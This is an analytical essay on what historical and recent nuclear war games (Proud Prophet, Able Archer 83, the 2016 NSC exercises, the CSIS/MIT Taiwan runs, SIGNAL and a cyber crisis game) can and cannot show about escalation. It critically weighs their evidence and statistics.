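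No Soviet official took part in Proud Prophet, so the game does not establish Frank Jones's conclusion that the American participants had misunderstood Soviet doctrine. It shows at most that the Americans playing Red had a different view of that doctrine from the Americans playing Blue. Red's specialists may well have known more, and the game may have been a memorable way to teach Weinberger what they knew. But playing it did not make their opinion more reliable.

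The available evidence about real Soviet intentions allows only a rough check on the game. According to *The Future Russian Way of War*, the Soviet Union wanted to keep a conflict from going nuclear so that it could win with conventional forces. Red's plan was consistent with this, since it proposed playing on Western cultural concerns to stop the West from using nuclear weapons. Yet in the game Red poisoned an allied capital and then attacked air bases with chemical weapons, which seems a poor way to keep NATO from using nuclear weapons. Perhaps Red expected to get away with it, or perhaps the organisers needed a war that would test the nuclear plans. The record is still thin on what Moscow would have done after the first nuclear explosion. The National Security Archive (2019), a Washington research institute that publishes declassified documents, describes Soviet nuclear strategy as "largely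 undocumented".

One finding holds even though all the players were American. Frank Jones attributes to the after-action report the remark that signals which seem clear to one side are "hard for the other side to understand, even in a game". Whoever wrote it, the remark repeats Schelling's argument about the hidden face, which requires only two separate teams. Red and Blue shared a language, a government and a direct line, and by all accounts still could not convince each other that a nuclear strike was meant to be limited. Real adversaries would have had fewer of those advantages, but a stronger wish to survive.

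### What one run can show

Frank Jones denies that the outcome was an aberration and points to games in 2004 and 2018 that ended similarly, but three games chosen for their endings cannot show how often such games end that way. The BETA game that Pauly recounts is a more useful comparison. It followed much the same path, from a NATO army in trouble in Germany to global war, but the control team took one of the decisive steps. In Proud Prophet, if the testimony about Weinberger is right, a sitting secretary of defense took the last step. That would make Proud Prophet better evidence of how far an official might go, but the released document cannot confirm that Weinberger took that step.

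Blue was also following NATO's strategy at the time, which was set out in a 1967 document called MC 14/3. The strategy had three stages: direct defence, deliberate escalation and general nuclear response. The last stage meant massive strikes on the enemy's nuclear forces, other military targets and, as required, cities and industry. Blue went through the three in order. The game is therefore better evidence of where this plan leads if the enemy keeps fighting than of how frightened people behave when left to themselves.

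A single run was a very useful test of that plan, which relied on the enemy stopping somewhere between the second stage and the third. Nobody in 1983 could rule out an enemy who would not stop, and against such an enemy the strategy would only add to the destruction. A planner could accept this criticism even while thinking Red's play quite unrealistic. But a planner who gave limited use, say, an even chance of ending a war could also accept it and keep the plan because the alternatives looked worse. One bad ending would give that planner little reason to change the estimate.

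### Whether the game changed policy

Bracken writes that Weinberger and Vessey found many strategic ideas of the time irresponsible or beyond American capabilities, and threw them out immediately. According to War Room, they discarded launch on warning (firing missiles after sensors detect an attack but before the enemy's warheads land) and the early use of nuclear weapons. Other retellings add that officials gave up the idea of controlling a nuclear war through limited strikes. These claims are mostly wrong as descriptions of government policy.

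Launch on warning had been part of American strategy since the late 1970s, and as the National Security Archive shows, successive presidents kept it. In his October 1981 directive on nuclear planning, Reagan told planners not to rely on it irrevocably, but also to leave Moscow uncertain about what the United States would do. This cautious position was in place before Weinberger played, so the game cannot have produced it. Long afterwards, as a candidate, George W. Bush criticised the high alert of American missiles, and Barack Obama called for a smaller role for launch under attack, a closely related option, but neither changed the posture as president.

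The game also seems unlikely to have discredited launch on warning, because in the sequence participants describe, nobody has to decide whether to fire in response to a warning signal. The strongest objections to launch on warning came from ordinary staff work. In 1979 William Odom, an officer on the White House national security staff, argued that the warning systems were not good enough, that the American missiles would hit empty Soviet silos, and that their explosions could destroy American warheads arriving later. His superiors disregarded him. That November, a false alarm at NORAD, the North American air defence command, was a real example of the danger.

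Plans for early nuclear use also lasted, and NATO kept MC 14/3 until 1991. In November 1983, five months after Proud Prophet, its headquarters rehearsed nuclear first use in an exercise called Able Archer 83. Nate Jones (2013) published several of the exercise's records in *The 1983 War Scare*, including a planning telegram from December 1982. NATO had therefore begun preparing the exercise before Weinberger played his game, and may not have had time to react to it. The retention of MC 14/3 is better evidence that the alliance did not abandon first use.

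Interest in limited strikes has lasted even longer. Whatever Weinberger concluded, his successors still wanted the option in 2018. That year, the Pentagon's Nuclear Posture Review called for a low-yield warhead for submarine missiles, so that the United States could answer a limited Russian attack without using a much larger weapon.

Some retellings also say the game turned attention towards the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's plan to shield the country from missiles. Reagan announced the plan on 23 March 1983, before play began.

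Bracken's narrower claim, that the game led Weinberger to stop some proposals for confronting the Soviet Union, is more plausible. When Reagan took office, the ideas competing for attention included killing the Soviet leadership, sending NATO armies into Eastern Europe, attacking Soviet bases in the Far East and persuading China to open a second front. A secretary of defense can stop such proposals without leaving any trace in later policy, so the documents cannot refute Bracken's claim. Bracken also reports that Weinberger learned from the game that the government was "woefully unprepared to deal with a crisis". Weinberger could learn this from his own confusion, even if Red represented the Soviet Union poorly. Bracken observed him during the game but published his account almost thirty years later. A 1983 record of Weinberger rejecting a particular plan because of the game would be much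 better evidence.

### Able Archer 83 and an ending written in advance

NATO headquarters wrote in its summary of Able Archer 83 that "Blue's use of nuclear weapons did not stop Orange's aggression," with Orange standing for the Soviet-led alliance. This resembles the main finding of Proud Prophet, but NATO staff had planned for Blue's first nuclear strike to fail because they wanted to practise requesting a second. Proud Prophet's ending, as far as anyone can tell, resulted from the players' choices.

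The exercise ran from 7 to 11 November 1983 and involved headquarters but no troops. In the written scenario, three days of fighting and widespread chemical attacks by Orange had taken place before the exercise started. On the first morning NATO's supreme commander asked for political guidance on nuclear weapons, and he later requested a first strike on fixed targets in Orange's satellite countries. Late on 9 November he asked to strike again. He received approval the next afternoon, and the second strike followed on the morning of 11 November. The exercise then ended on schedule. The organisers played most of the allied governments that had to be consulted, since only the United States and Britain sent teams, both of them small.

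Limited nuclear use failed in Able Archer because the scriptwriters needed it to, so the exercise is not a second piece of evidence about how the Soviet Union would respond. An exercise like this can test whether the procedures work. After a similar exercise in March 1983, Wintex-Cimex, officials found that NATO's equipment had rejected 251 of the 522 teletype messages that the Pentagon sent to its headquarters in Belgium. A fault of that kind would hamper any nuclear plan, whatever the Soviet Union intended.

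Able Archer may also have provoked a reaction from real Soviet commanders, which Proud Prophet could not do. Proud Prophet's red team had hidden its mobilisation behind a training exercise, and in 1983 Soviet intelligence officers were watching NATO for signs of a surprise attack. During the manoeuvres leading up to Able Archer, 170 flights carried 19,000 American soldiers to Europe in radio silence. An American intelligence estimate of May 1984 reported that Soviet air units in Germany and Poland had gone on high alert during the exercise and readied nuclear strike forces.

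How much Able Archer frightened the Soviets is still disputed. Senior NATO participants told the headquarters' historian in 2006 that they remembered no unusual Soviet reaction, but Nate Jones points out that American officials had removed references to such a reaction from the intelligence they shared with their allies. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, a Soviet chief of staff, later told an interviewer that he did not remember Able Archer. He had considered Autumn Forge and Reforger, the much larger manoeuvres with real troops that preceded it, the most dangerous NATO exercises.

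## Repeated games: the White House in 2016 and Taiwan scenarios in 2024

The Pentagon played Proud Prophet only once, so nobody knows whether different players would have stopped the war sooner. In the summer of 2016 the National Security Council, which coordinates foreign and military policy for the White House, gave the same nuclear crisis to two groups of officials, and they chose opposite responses. In 2024 researchers from MIT and the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, ran a war game about Taiwan fifteen times. Repeating a game shows how much its result depends on the players and on luck, but it can't expose a mistake in the assumptions that all the runs share.

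### Two groups of officials and one Russian strike

The journalist Fred Kaplan first reported the 2016 games in his book *The Bomb* (2020), based on interviews. Later retellings, such as Schlosser's *The threat of nuclear war is growing by the day* and The Insider's *Not waiting but preparing*, take their facts from the book, so they do not confirm it independently.

In the scenario, Russia invades a Baltic member of NATO. The alliance is winning with conventional forces when Russia fires a low-yield nuclear weapon at NATO troops or a NATO base. The first group to play were the deputies, the second-ranking officials of the main departments and the military. They first discussed which nuclear weapons to fire back and at what. Then Colin Kahl, an adviser to Vice President Joe Biden, argued that Russia had just become the first country to use a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. The United States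 could unite the world against Russia, but would lose that chance if it used a nuclear weapon too. According to The Insider, the civilians and the generals agreed after hours of debate that at least the first response should be conventional.

A month later the principals, including cabinet secretaries and military chiefs, took up the same scenario. Somebody repeated Kahl's argument. Ash Carter, who had discussed the Berlin games with Schelling in 1988 and was now secretary of defense, answered that allies would stop trusting American guarantees if Washington did not reply in kind. His side prevailed, but the principals had trouble choosing a target. Kaliningrad is Russian territory, so a strike there might provoke one on the United States. A strike on the invading army would kill civilians in the country NATO was defending. Most of them eventually settled on Belarus, a Russian ally that had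 not taken part in the invasion. In *The threat of nuclear war hangs over the Russia-Ukraine crisis* (KUNR, 2022), Kaplan says the game ended there because nobody wanted to play out what would happen next.

Kaplan has also told the ending differently. In an interview with Stover (2020), *Trump’s nuclear insecurities and other secrets from the author of “The Bomb”*, he said the principals "couldn't come up with any answer" about where to aim. Perhaps Belarus was a compromise that few of them believed in. If so, they had agreed that they must use a nuclear weapon without agreeing that any particular strike made sense.

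These players were the people who would have advised the President in a real crisis, so Levine's complaint about "ersatz people" does not apply to the American side. But none of the accounts mentions a red team to play Russia, and the organisers had decided beforehand that Russia would fire. Without a separate opponent, this was hardly a game by Schelling's definition, and it is evidence only about how American officials would argue after a Russian strike.

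Two runs cannot show whether the groups disagreed because of the offices their members held or because of their personalities. Cabinet secretaries deal with allies and may care more about American credibility, but the groups also contained different people, with Kahl persuading one and Carter the other. The runs were also not independent. Kaplan told Stover that the principals took up the deputies' recommendation and roundly rejected it, so the second game was partly a review of the first. The games are still a counterexample to any confident claim about what Washington would do, because a planner in Moscow who was sure of a nuclear reply, or sure that there would be none, would have been wrong about one of the two groups.

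When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, journalists went back to these games for guidance. The Insider added an exercise from 2020, in which the United States chose a limited nuclear response to a Russian strike on an American facility in Europe, and reported that two of three high-level games pointed to nuclear retaliation. That tally is a poor basis for an estimate because it includes only games whose results became public. The Pentagon chose to publicise the 2020 exercise a week after announcing that it had deployed the low-yield warhead it had wanted since 2018 for such a response. It kept the results of other games secret, including an extensive series on Ukraine in 2019. One participant in that series told Schlosser only that "there were no happy outcomes".

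### Fifteen invasions of Taiwan

The CSIS and MIT study avoids this problem because it reports all of its runs. Mark Cancian, Matthew Cancian and Eric Heginbotham published it in December 2024 as *Confronting Armageddon*. The Defense Department paid for the research, according to CSIS's page for the study, *Wargaming Nuclear Deterrence and Its Failures in a U.S.–China Conflict over Taiwan*. The team adapted the conventional game from CSIS's *The First Battle of the Next War*, moving the war to 2028 and adding nuclear weapons. CSIS had run the original game 24 times, and China's invasion usually failed.

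Each run had an American, a Japanese and a Chinese team, and the American team also commanded Taiwan's forces. The 85 players came from the government, the armed forces, universities and research institutes, and all but one played only once. That averages about two players per team, fewer than the three to fifteen that William Jones recommended, so a single forceful player could decide a country's strategy.

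Each turn covered three and a half days. The teams moved their forces, and the organisers took the results of battles from probability tables based on military research and calculated nuclear damage largely with a Defense Department model. After every turn, each team could offer a ceasefire. The team could demand that the Chinese troops on Taiwan surrender or that the Americans withdraw, or propose one of two milder settlements that let the loser save face. Under a phased withdrawal, China took its troops home and got its prisoners back. Under an enclave, China kept the part of the island it held.

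The players acted as regional military commanders, so they could only recommend nuclear use to their national leaders. The control team played those leaders and, without telling the players in advance, approved every request because the researchers wanted to observe as much nuclear use as possible. The players were told to win "preferably without the use of nuclear weapons", but were also warned that failure would have national and personal consequences.

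The researchers varied two conditions. On the Chinese mainland, American forces were allowed to strike either nothing, only targets that clearly had no nuclear role, or anything. China had either an arsenal designed to survive an attack or one that was less secure but included low-yield weapons. The researchers ran each of the six combinations two or three times, too few to isolate the effect of either condition, which a large experiment with random assignment could do.

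| Nuclear use | Runs | How the war ended |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | Phased withdrawal (3), enclave (1), no settlement (1) |
| China only explodes a weapon at high altitude, to disrupt electronics | 2 | Phased withdrawal |
| China strikes; the United States gives way without firing | 2 | Enclave |
| China strikes; the United States attacks Chinese nuclear forces, then gives way | 1 | Enclave |
| China strikes; the United States hits the Chinese troops on Taiwan | 1 | Return to the pre-war situation |
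| China strikes; both sides end up attacking cities | 3 | General nuclear war |
| The United States strikes Chinese nuclear forces first | 1 | Enclave |

Runs that began similarly could end very differently. In the second run, China destroyed the Taiwanese leadership's bunker in Taipei with one low-yield nuclear weapon on the twelfth day, killing an estimated 80,000 people. The Americans kept fighting conventionally. Nine days later China threatened Japan with nuclear attack, the Americans fired first at the Chinese city of Ningbo, and a general nuclear exchange followed. In the thirteenth run, China used nineteen low-yield weapons against Taiwanese troops and another at high altitude, and the American team accepted an enclave.

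According to the report, the one exception to this unpredictability was that attacks on cities always provoked attacks on cities. Its notes on the runs do not quite support this, because in the sixth run China hit Honolulu with a nuclear weapon and the American team conceded instead of retaliating. The general wars also started in more than one way. In the tenth run, the Americans answered a nuclear attack on their ships with conventional strikes, and China then attacked American cities after an ultimatum expired. The rule still looks sensible as a warning about what an attack on cities risks.

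### Why the teams used nuclear weapons

Teams faced the most pressure to use nuclear weapons when they thought they were about to lose. Twelve of the fifteen China teams found their invasion failing, usually between the third and fifth weeks, when they had lost too many ships to keep their troops supplied. Seven of the twelve then asked for nuclear strikes. The researchers call this "gambling for resurrection", because the teams feared that losing could bring down the Communist Party and took a terrible risk for the chance of a settlement. Only one American team used nuclear weapons first. The United States and Japan typically lost 270 aircraft and 20 ships in the first week, and this team thought it was losing, not realising that the war would probably turn in its favour. It fired more than a thousand warheads at Chinese nuclear forces.

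China was often defeated because the organisers' tables tended to give it early success and then growing supply problems. The researchers therefore had few runs in which to see whether China held back when it was winning. The timing of decisions within each run is better evidence. Apart from two teams that opened with a high-altitude explosion, the China teams waited until their invasion was in trouble before using nuclear weapons.

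It is much less certain that Beijing would do the same. Several China specialists who took part thought that China's leaders would find a nuclear attack on Taiwan abhorrent, since they regard the Taiwanese as compatriots. Yet in six of the seven runs in which a failing China team launched nuclear strikes, it struck Taiwan. Players chose Taiwan because they expected attacks on American or Japanese territory to bring retaliation, and because moving ships are hard to hit with nuclear missiles. This reasoning is militarily sound, but it came from American professionals. Only about a quarter of those playing China were experts on the country, and the experts disagreed over whether its leaders would gamble at all.

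Cancian and colleagues told the players to judge nuclear weapons by their military usefulness and left moral and political considerations to leaders who never refused a request. They think real leaders would be more likely to show restraint. There was also no Taiwanese team, so Taiwan could not surrender after a nuclear attack. They therefore say repeatedly that the study does not estimate how likely nuclear use would be in a real war. Despite their instructions, many players said they were determined not to use nuclear weapons, some because they wanted to preserve the taboo.

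### What three in fifteen means

Three of the fifteen runs, or 20 per cent, ended in general nuclear war. Suppose somebody ignored the authors' warning and wanted to know how precise that figure was. The Wilson interval is a standard way to express the uncertainty in a proportion from a small sample. It contains every underlying rate that would make the observed result reasonably unsurprising. With *p* for the observed proportion, *n* for the number of runs and *z* = 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence, its limits are:

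(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Putting in *p* = 0.2 and *n* = 15 gives (0.328 ± 0.240) / 1.256, or about 7 to 45 per cent. If the researchers ran the game thousands of times, general war might turn out to be rare or to happen in almost half the runs, and either would be compatible with what they saw.

The calculation treats the fifteen runs as independent draws from one process, although the conditions varied and the researchers invited the players. More runs would narrow the range. Thirty general wars in 150 runs, for example, would give an interval of about 14 to 27 per cent. But this would only estimate more precisely how often such players reach general war in a game with these rules and a control team that approves everything. The rate in a real war could be far lower than 7 per cent if leaders refused most of the requests, or higher than 45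 per cent if fear or broken communications made them fire by mistake. The interval measures only chance variation between runs, and the difference between the game and a real war is probably a larger source of error.

Within days of the study's publication, the blog post *Nuclear War Games* (Lawyers, Guns & Money) cited its three general wars alongside Proud Prophet and concluded that actions on the battlefield cannot control nuclear escalation once it has started. The study concluded only that nobody can control it *reliably*. Eight runs included nuclear strikes, not counting those with only a high-altitude explosion, and five of the eight stopped short of general war. The Wilson interval for three general wars in eight runs is 14 to 69 per cent, so the games are consistent with escalation usually stopping short of general war or usually reaching it. A government might reasonably find either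 prospect intolerable, but that judgement would rest on the stakes rather than on how often escalation stopped in the games.

### The dispute over the American arsenal

Some of the study's policy recommendations depend on its results much more than others. The best supported is that Washington should work out in advance what face-saving terms it could offer China if China were losing. This recommendation assumes only that a cornered government might gamble, and seven teams of professionals judged the gamble worth taking.

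The study also advises against ruling out conventional strikes on the Chinese mainland, since none of these led a China team to consider nuclear use seriously. Only two of the three sets of rules allowed such strikes, so only about ten runs can have tested this. By the same calculation, ten runs without a nuclear reply would still be compatible with an underlying rate of up to 28 per cent. However, CNAS (2023) reports that in one of two Taiwan exercises held by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, the China team hit Guam with a low-yield nuclear weapon in response to attacks on its mainland.

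The report recommends that if the United States does answer a Chinese nuclear strike with one of its own, it should target Chinese forces in or around Taiwan. An American team did this in one run, using about ten weapons. The war ended on good terms for the United States, but China had nearly fired again, and gave way only after the Americans promised not to recognise Taiwanese independence. This single run makes the option worth studying, but it is much too little evidence to rank the option above the others.

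The most contested recommendation is that the United States build no more nuclear weapons than it already plans. Matthew Cancian (2025) argues for this at greater length in *What Wargames Reveal About Expanding the U.S. Nuclear Arsenal*, against those who want a larger and more varied arsenal. All seven China teams that launched nuclear strikes knew that the United States could devastate their country, and it made no difference to them whether it might respond with 300 or 1,000 warheads. No American team felt that it lacked a suitable weapon. American teams tried twice to destroy China's nuclear forces, and each time China kept enough mobile missiles to hit American territory and obtain an enclave. Cancian adds that expansion would take money from the conventional forces that could prevent an invasion, tempt officials to use nuclear weapons first, and make arms control harder.

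The games are strong evidence against the claim that nuclear superiority reliably deters. The United States had about 1,550 warheads to China's 840 in every run, and China used nuclear weapons anyway. The games are weaker evidence that a bigger advantage would change nothing, because the researchers varied China's arsenal but never America's. For that second claim, Cancian has to rely partly on the players' stated reasons. He also has some indirect support, because China's forces became harder to destroy during most runs as it readied and dispersed its warheads, and this had no visible effect on its decisions. But players may find it easier than real leaders would to treat 300 warheads and 1,000 as equivalent, because no real cities are at risk.

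Supporters of a larger arsenal reply that deterring China over Taiwan is only one of its purposes. A bipartisan commission on American nuclear strategy argued in 2023 that China's growing forces gave the United States more targets to cover. The strategists Vipin Narang and Pranay Vaddi worry that Russia, China and North Korea might act together. The study did not test this possibility, because its scenario assumed that no other hostile power would take advantage of the war. Matthew Cancian acknowledges that many American players worried about Russia when deciding how to respond to China, and the 2024 report accepts that planning for two simultaneous wars might require more weapons.

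The Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute that favours expanding the US nuclear arsenal, held its own Taiwan exercise in October 2025. *Limited Nuclear War Over Taiwan* (Keay and Peters, 2026) describes a single run with fifteen players, set in 2030. Three weeks into the invasion, about 20,000 Chinese troops held a position on the island, and the Americans had less than 40 per cent of what they needed in some categories of munitions and fuel. Chinese forces broke out of their beachhead in the third turn. In the fourth and last turn, the American team was almost out of precision weapons and jet fuel, and it used nuclear weapons against Chinese air bases, including some on the mainland.

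The Americans were losing when they used nuclear weapons, and the China team never seriously considered using them first because it was winning. This looks like the main CSIS and MIT finding with the countries reversed. Keay and Peters instead present it as a challenge to the theory of gambling for resurrection, because the Americans used nuclear weapons as a deliberate military tool and the survival of their government was not at stake. The more interesting difference is that the Americans in the Heritage exercise turned to nuclear weapons mainly to replace exhausted conventional ones, which no team did in the CSIS and MIT games, possibly because the Heritage scenario began with severe shortages.

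The exercise offers little support for its conclusions about the arsenal. Its stated purpose was to find gaps in American capabilities, and the organisers gave China the advantage in shorter-range nuclear weapons that they then identified as a problem. They conclude that rough parity would cancel this advantage, but they did not play a version with parity. They also say that the players kept nuclear escalation below a large-scale exchange, but the game stopped after the first nuclear strike, as the principals' game had in 2016, and they write elsewhere in the paper that a large-scale exchange would have followed if play had continued. Keay and Peters do call their findings hypotheses, and plan to replay the scenario thousands of times with language models, though the very narrow intervals this would produce would describe only the models' behaviour.

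Some newer work comes closer to the supporters' best argument. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Toward Improved Theories of Victory in Conflicts with Nuclear Armed Adversaries* (2026) describes a game with crises in several regions at once, in which China invaded Taiwan by the third and last move. In workshop material, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026) also noted that few war games have designs suited to building knowledge across runs, and adopted a platform meant for repeated play. Repeated runs of a game with several adversaries could test whether American players run short of nuclear weapons when Russia and China act together, but the organisers would have to vary the size of the American arsenal, which neither the CSIS and MIT team nor Heritage did.

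## Controlled experiments with nuclear crisis games

The organisers of the Taiwan games did not vary the American arsenal to compare the results, but RAND had tried comparisons of that kind in games about superpower crises as the Cold War was ending. In *Superpower Crises in a Less Confrontational World*, Niblack and Kanter (1990) wanted to see whether games could test hypotheses about crises as well as train the people who manage them. They recorded the play for later analysis and designed the game so that they could change key variables and run it again.

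Earlier RAND games had come close to controlled experiments. In 1955, the referees could replay a game from an earlier move, changing what a team did but not the situation it faced. Averch and Lavin called their three European games "gaming experiments", but so much changed between games that nobody could tell what had caused a difference in play.

Rerunning a game does not by itself remove William Jones's objection that the players are never quite the same twice. Experimenters therefore use many teams and assign them at random. In the island crisis, a coin toss before each run could decide whether Red receives Blue's note publicly or privately. Some Red teams will be hotheaded, but because the toss does not depend on temperament, they will tend to be spread across both conditions, though not perfectly evenly. Random assignment secures internal validity because the researcher can calculate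 how large a difference luck alone would probably produce and attribute a larger one to the note.

Goldblum and Reddie (2023), in *Integrating the Art and Science of Wargaming*, argue that analysts should draw conclusions about causes only from games run as controlled experiments. They regard a game played once as showing one possible future among several. They also share Tecott's worry about the influence of control teams.

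### SIGNAL and low-yield weapons

Strategists have argued since the 1950s about whether smaller nuclear weapons make nuclear war more likely, and the Pentagon's plan for a low-yield submarine warhead revived the argument in 2018. Supporters think such weapons give a government a believable way to respond to a limited attack. Opponents think leaders will be more willing to fire a weapon that kills fewer civilians, and that an enemy who sees a missile coming cannot tell how powerful its warhead is. Reddie and Goldblum (2023) studied this question in *Evidence of the unthinkable* with an online game called SIGNAL, the Strategic Interaction Game between Nuclear Armed Lands. In Popular Science's *How a video game could help us better understand nuclear war*, Reddie calls the question their "toy problem".

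Three players, each at a web browser, rule invented countries called Green, Purple and Orange on a map of hexagons. Over five rounds they compete for the highest score by building towns and bases, gathering resources and losing as little territory as possible. In each round they first place tokens where they might act and lay cards face down. Opponents can see from the back of a card that it is nuclear but not which nuclear weapon it is, which creates something like the uncertainty about warheads. The players then decide, in random order, which cards to use. A high-yield weapon permanently destroys six hexagons and a low-yield weapon destroys one. A third nuclear weapon produces an electromagnetic pulse that disables the infrastructure on one hexagon. Fixed rules determine every result, so the game needs no control team.

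Only Green and Purple had nuclear weapons. In 209 games they had only high-yield weapons, and in another 216 they also had the low-yield and pulse weapons, which Reddie and Goldblum call "tailored." The players included people from a social science laboratory at Berkeley and from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay.

Reddie and Goldblum analysed the results with logistic regression, a standard method for outcomes that either happen or do not. In its simplest form the model is:

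log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*

In the logistic model ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*, *p* is the probability that somebody uses a nuclear weapon during a game, and *x* is 1 if the game includes tailored weapons and 0 if it does not. The estimates were 0.981 for *b*₀ and 0.021 for *b*₁. Without tailored weapons, the odds of nuclear use, *p*/(1 − *p*), were therefore e^0.981, or 2.67, which is a probability of 73 per cent. Tailored weapons raised the odds by 2 per cent, and the probability still rounds to 73 per cent.

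The standard error of *b*₁ was 0.218, about ten times the estimate itself. The 95 per cent interval runs from odds a third lower to odds more than 50 per cent higher. If the rate without tailored weapons was 73 per cent, the rate with them could be from about 64 to 81 per cent. The results make a very large effect within the game unlikely, but are consistent with a moderate one in either direction.

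Players also knew that the game had five rounds, so in the last one they could fire without fear of retaliation. Reddie and Goldblum repeated the analysis without the final round. The gap widened, with the odds 24 per cent higher when players had tailored weapons, but chance could still easily explain the difference.

### The survey beside the game

To compare methods, Reddie and Goldblum put similar situations to 208 people in a survey experiment. Respondents advised the leader of an invented country as an adversary planned a military base nearby, an unidentified attacker struck the country's computers, and finally a nuclear threat arose. Half of the respondents had only high-yield weapons, and the other half also had tailored weapons. The adversary always had the same kinds of weapons as the respondent's country. The percentages in the table are calculated from the published regression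 coefficients.

| Outcome | High-yield weapons only | Tailored weapons as well | Could luck easily explain the difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game: any nuclear use | 73% | 73% | Yes |
| Game: any nuclear use before the final round | 61% | 66% | Yes |
| Survey: recommends any nuclear option | 33% | 64% | No |
| Survey: ranks a nuclear option in the top three | 28% | 47% | No |
| Survey: ranks a nuclear option first | 9% | 15% | Yes |
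| Survey: recommends high-yield use | 33% | 20% | No |

Reddie and Goldblum conclude that the two methods together give limited support to the view that tailored weapons make nuclear use more likely. Nearly all of that support comes from the survey, and the survey's design produced some of it. Respondents with tailored weapons had three nuclear options instead of one, and could recommend as many policies as they liked. Someone choosing half the options at random would have been more likely to pick at least one nuclear option from the longer list. Random assignment establishes that the different arsenals caused the difference in answers, but not whether they did so by making nuclear war more acceptable or only by adding nuclear options to the list. The rankings are less vulnerable to this problem, and they show a smaller effect the more strongly respondents committed to the nuclear option.

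Results from both methods suggest substitution, in which people use low-yield weapons in place of high-yield ones. The effect was clear in the survey but only about two percentage points in the game, which could easily be due to chance. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026), a study of biases in nuclear decisions, discusses a possible mechanism, in which an option that people would otherwise reject can look attractive beside another one. A low-yield strike may seem moderate mainly because the high-yield strike is on the same list. Researchers could test this by giving some respondents low-yield weapons without high-yield ones, a condition that neither the game nor the survey included.

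The high rate of nuclear use in SIGNAL is a larger problem for interpreting it. Players used nuclear weapons in almost three quarters of SIGNAL games, but in only two of the 26 Pentagon-era games that Pauly studied. The scoring may be responsible, because a player can win by wrecking a rival's country. Sandia National Labs, which took part in the project, lists neutrality among the requirements for an experimental game, meaning that the design should not bias players on the question it is meant to answer. SIGNAL does not favor either arsenal, but it probably favors firing over holding back. Players who readily use a weapon that destroys six hexagons have little need for a smaller one to justify nuclear use. The policy debate concerns officials who might refuse to fire a large weapon but be tempted by a small one. SIGNAL could therefore show no effect from smaller weapons among its players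 even if the effect on officials were large.

The experiment also changed both countries' arsenals at once. Having a small weapon might tempt a player to fire, while facing an enemy with small weapons might make the player more careful, and the two effects could cancel out. Reddie and Goldblum also dropped games that lasted fewer than three rounds or that somebody left early. This was reasonable, but people may be more likely to quit after a nuclear attack, and if the type of weapon affects how many quit, the remaining games are no longer a fair random comparison. Dropout rates for the two conditions would help show whether this happened.

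### Cyber attacks on nuclear command

In 1987 Ash Carter, who later played in the 2016 White House games, warned that superpowers "can come to fear their vulnerability so much" that they consider striking first. He was writing about the systems that warn leaders of an attack and carry their orders to fire. Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) tested a modern version of this fear in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, in which the threat to those systems is a cyber attack.

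The International Crisis Wargame had 580 players in 115 teams, at eleven locations including the US Naval War College, Stanford, Norway, Argentina and an online version. More than half had at least fifteen years of professional experience. Each team of four to six people played the cabinet of "Our State", a state as strong as its nuclear-armed neighbour, "Other State". In the first scenario, Other State stirs up an uprising in Gray Region, a semi-autonomous part of Our State, and declares that it now rules the region. In the second, it invades Our State, mobilises its nuclear forces and considers using them first. The second scenario was the same whatever the team had done in the first, and 97 of the 115 teams played it. For each scenario, the team wrote a plan and chose from a list of sixteen actions. The game lasted about three hours.

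The researchers randomly assigned each team to one of four conditions. Some teams learned that they had an exploit, a way to break into Other State's nuclear command system and disable its ability to launch. Some learned that Other State had such an exploit against them. Others learned both, or neither. The two briefings said, in almost the same words, that the attack had "a high probability of success" but would work for an unknown length of time.

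| Outcome | Exploit only | Exploit and weakness | Weakness only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First scenario: nuclear forces on alert | 41% | 38% | 28% | 28% |
| First scenario: nuclear use | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Second scenario: nuclear use | 21% | 11% | 0% | 0% |

Nine of the 97 teams used nuclear weapons in the second scenario, and all nine were among the roughly half of teams that had an exploit. If exploits made no difference, the chance of this would be roughly (1/2)⁹, or about 1 in 500. Because exploits were assigned at random, a critic can't say that aggressive people had sought them out. The smaller differences are much less certain. The gap between 21 and 11 per cent amounts to two or three teams, and the gap in alerts in the first scenario could also easily be luck.

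No team with only a weakness used nuclear weapons, and no team's plan cited fear of its weakness as a reason to use them. Among teams with an exploit, those that also had a weakness fired less often than those that did not. Many players said the weakness had made them more cautious, some because they doubted that their own weapons would work. This is good evidence against a strong and immediate urge to strike first. But only a little over twenty teams with a weakness alone played the second scenario. By the method used for the Taiwan runs, the absence of nuclear use among so few teams is compatible with an underlying rate of up to about 15 per cent, which would be alarming in a real crisis.

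More worryingly, some teams responded to the weakness by giving lower-ranking commanders authority to launch, or by planning to let machines do it, so that an attack on the command system could not prevent retaliation. One team ordered its commanders to answer even a successful cyber attack on that system with nuclear weapons. Nobody in the game fired because of such an order, but the game had no later move in which an accident or a misread signal could have triggered a launch.

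### Confidence or overconfidence?

In the second scenario, 82 per cent of the teams with only an exploit used it, as did 92 per cent of those that also had a weakness. Teams often used it as part of a counterforce campaign, an attempt to destroy or disable the enemy's nuclear forces. Schneider and colleagues found explicit counterforce plans in the written answers of 43 teams. Twenty of these plans relied on the cyber attack, nineteen combined it with other attacks such as air strikes, and four left it out.

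Schneider and colleagues blame overconfidence, but their experiment did not vary confidence. It varied whether a team had an exploit, and the briefing said the exploit would probably work, so a team that believed the briefing and acted on it was not necessarily overconfident. Testing the explanation would require telling some teams that the exploit was reliable and others that it was doubtful. Schneider and colleagues do suggest changing the exploit's description in future work. They deliberately made the exploit very powerful so that, if it had no effect, nobody could object that a stronger one would have mattered.

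Two other findings support their explanation better. Players trusted their own exploit more than they feared the enemy's, although the two were described in nearly identical words. And over 30 per cent of the teams without an exploit wrote one into their plans for the second scenario. These teams already believed in cyber weapons before the game, since nothing in the briefing justified that belief. None of them used nuclear weapons, however, so belief in a cyber attack alone does not seem to lead a team to use them.

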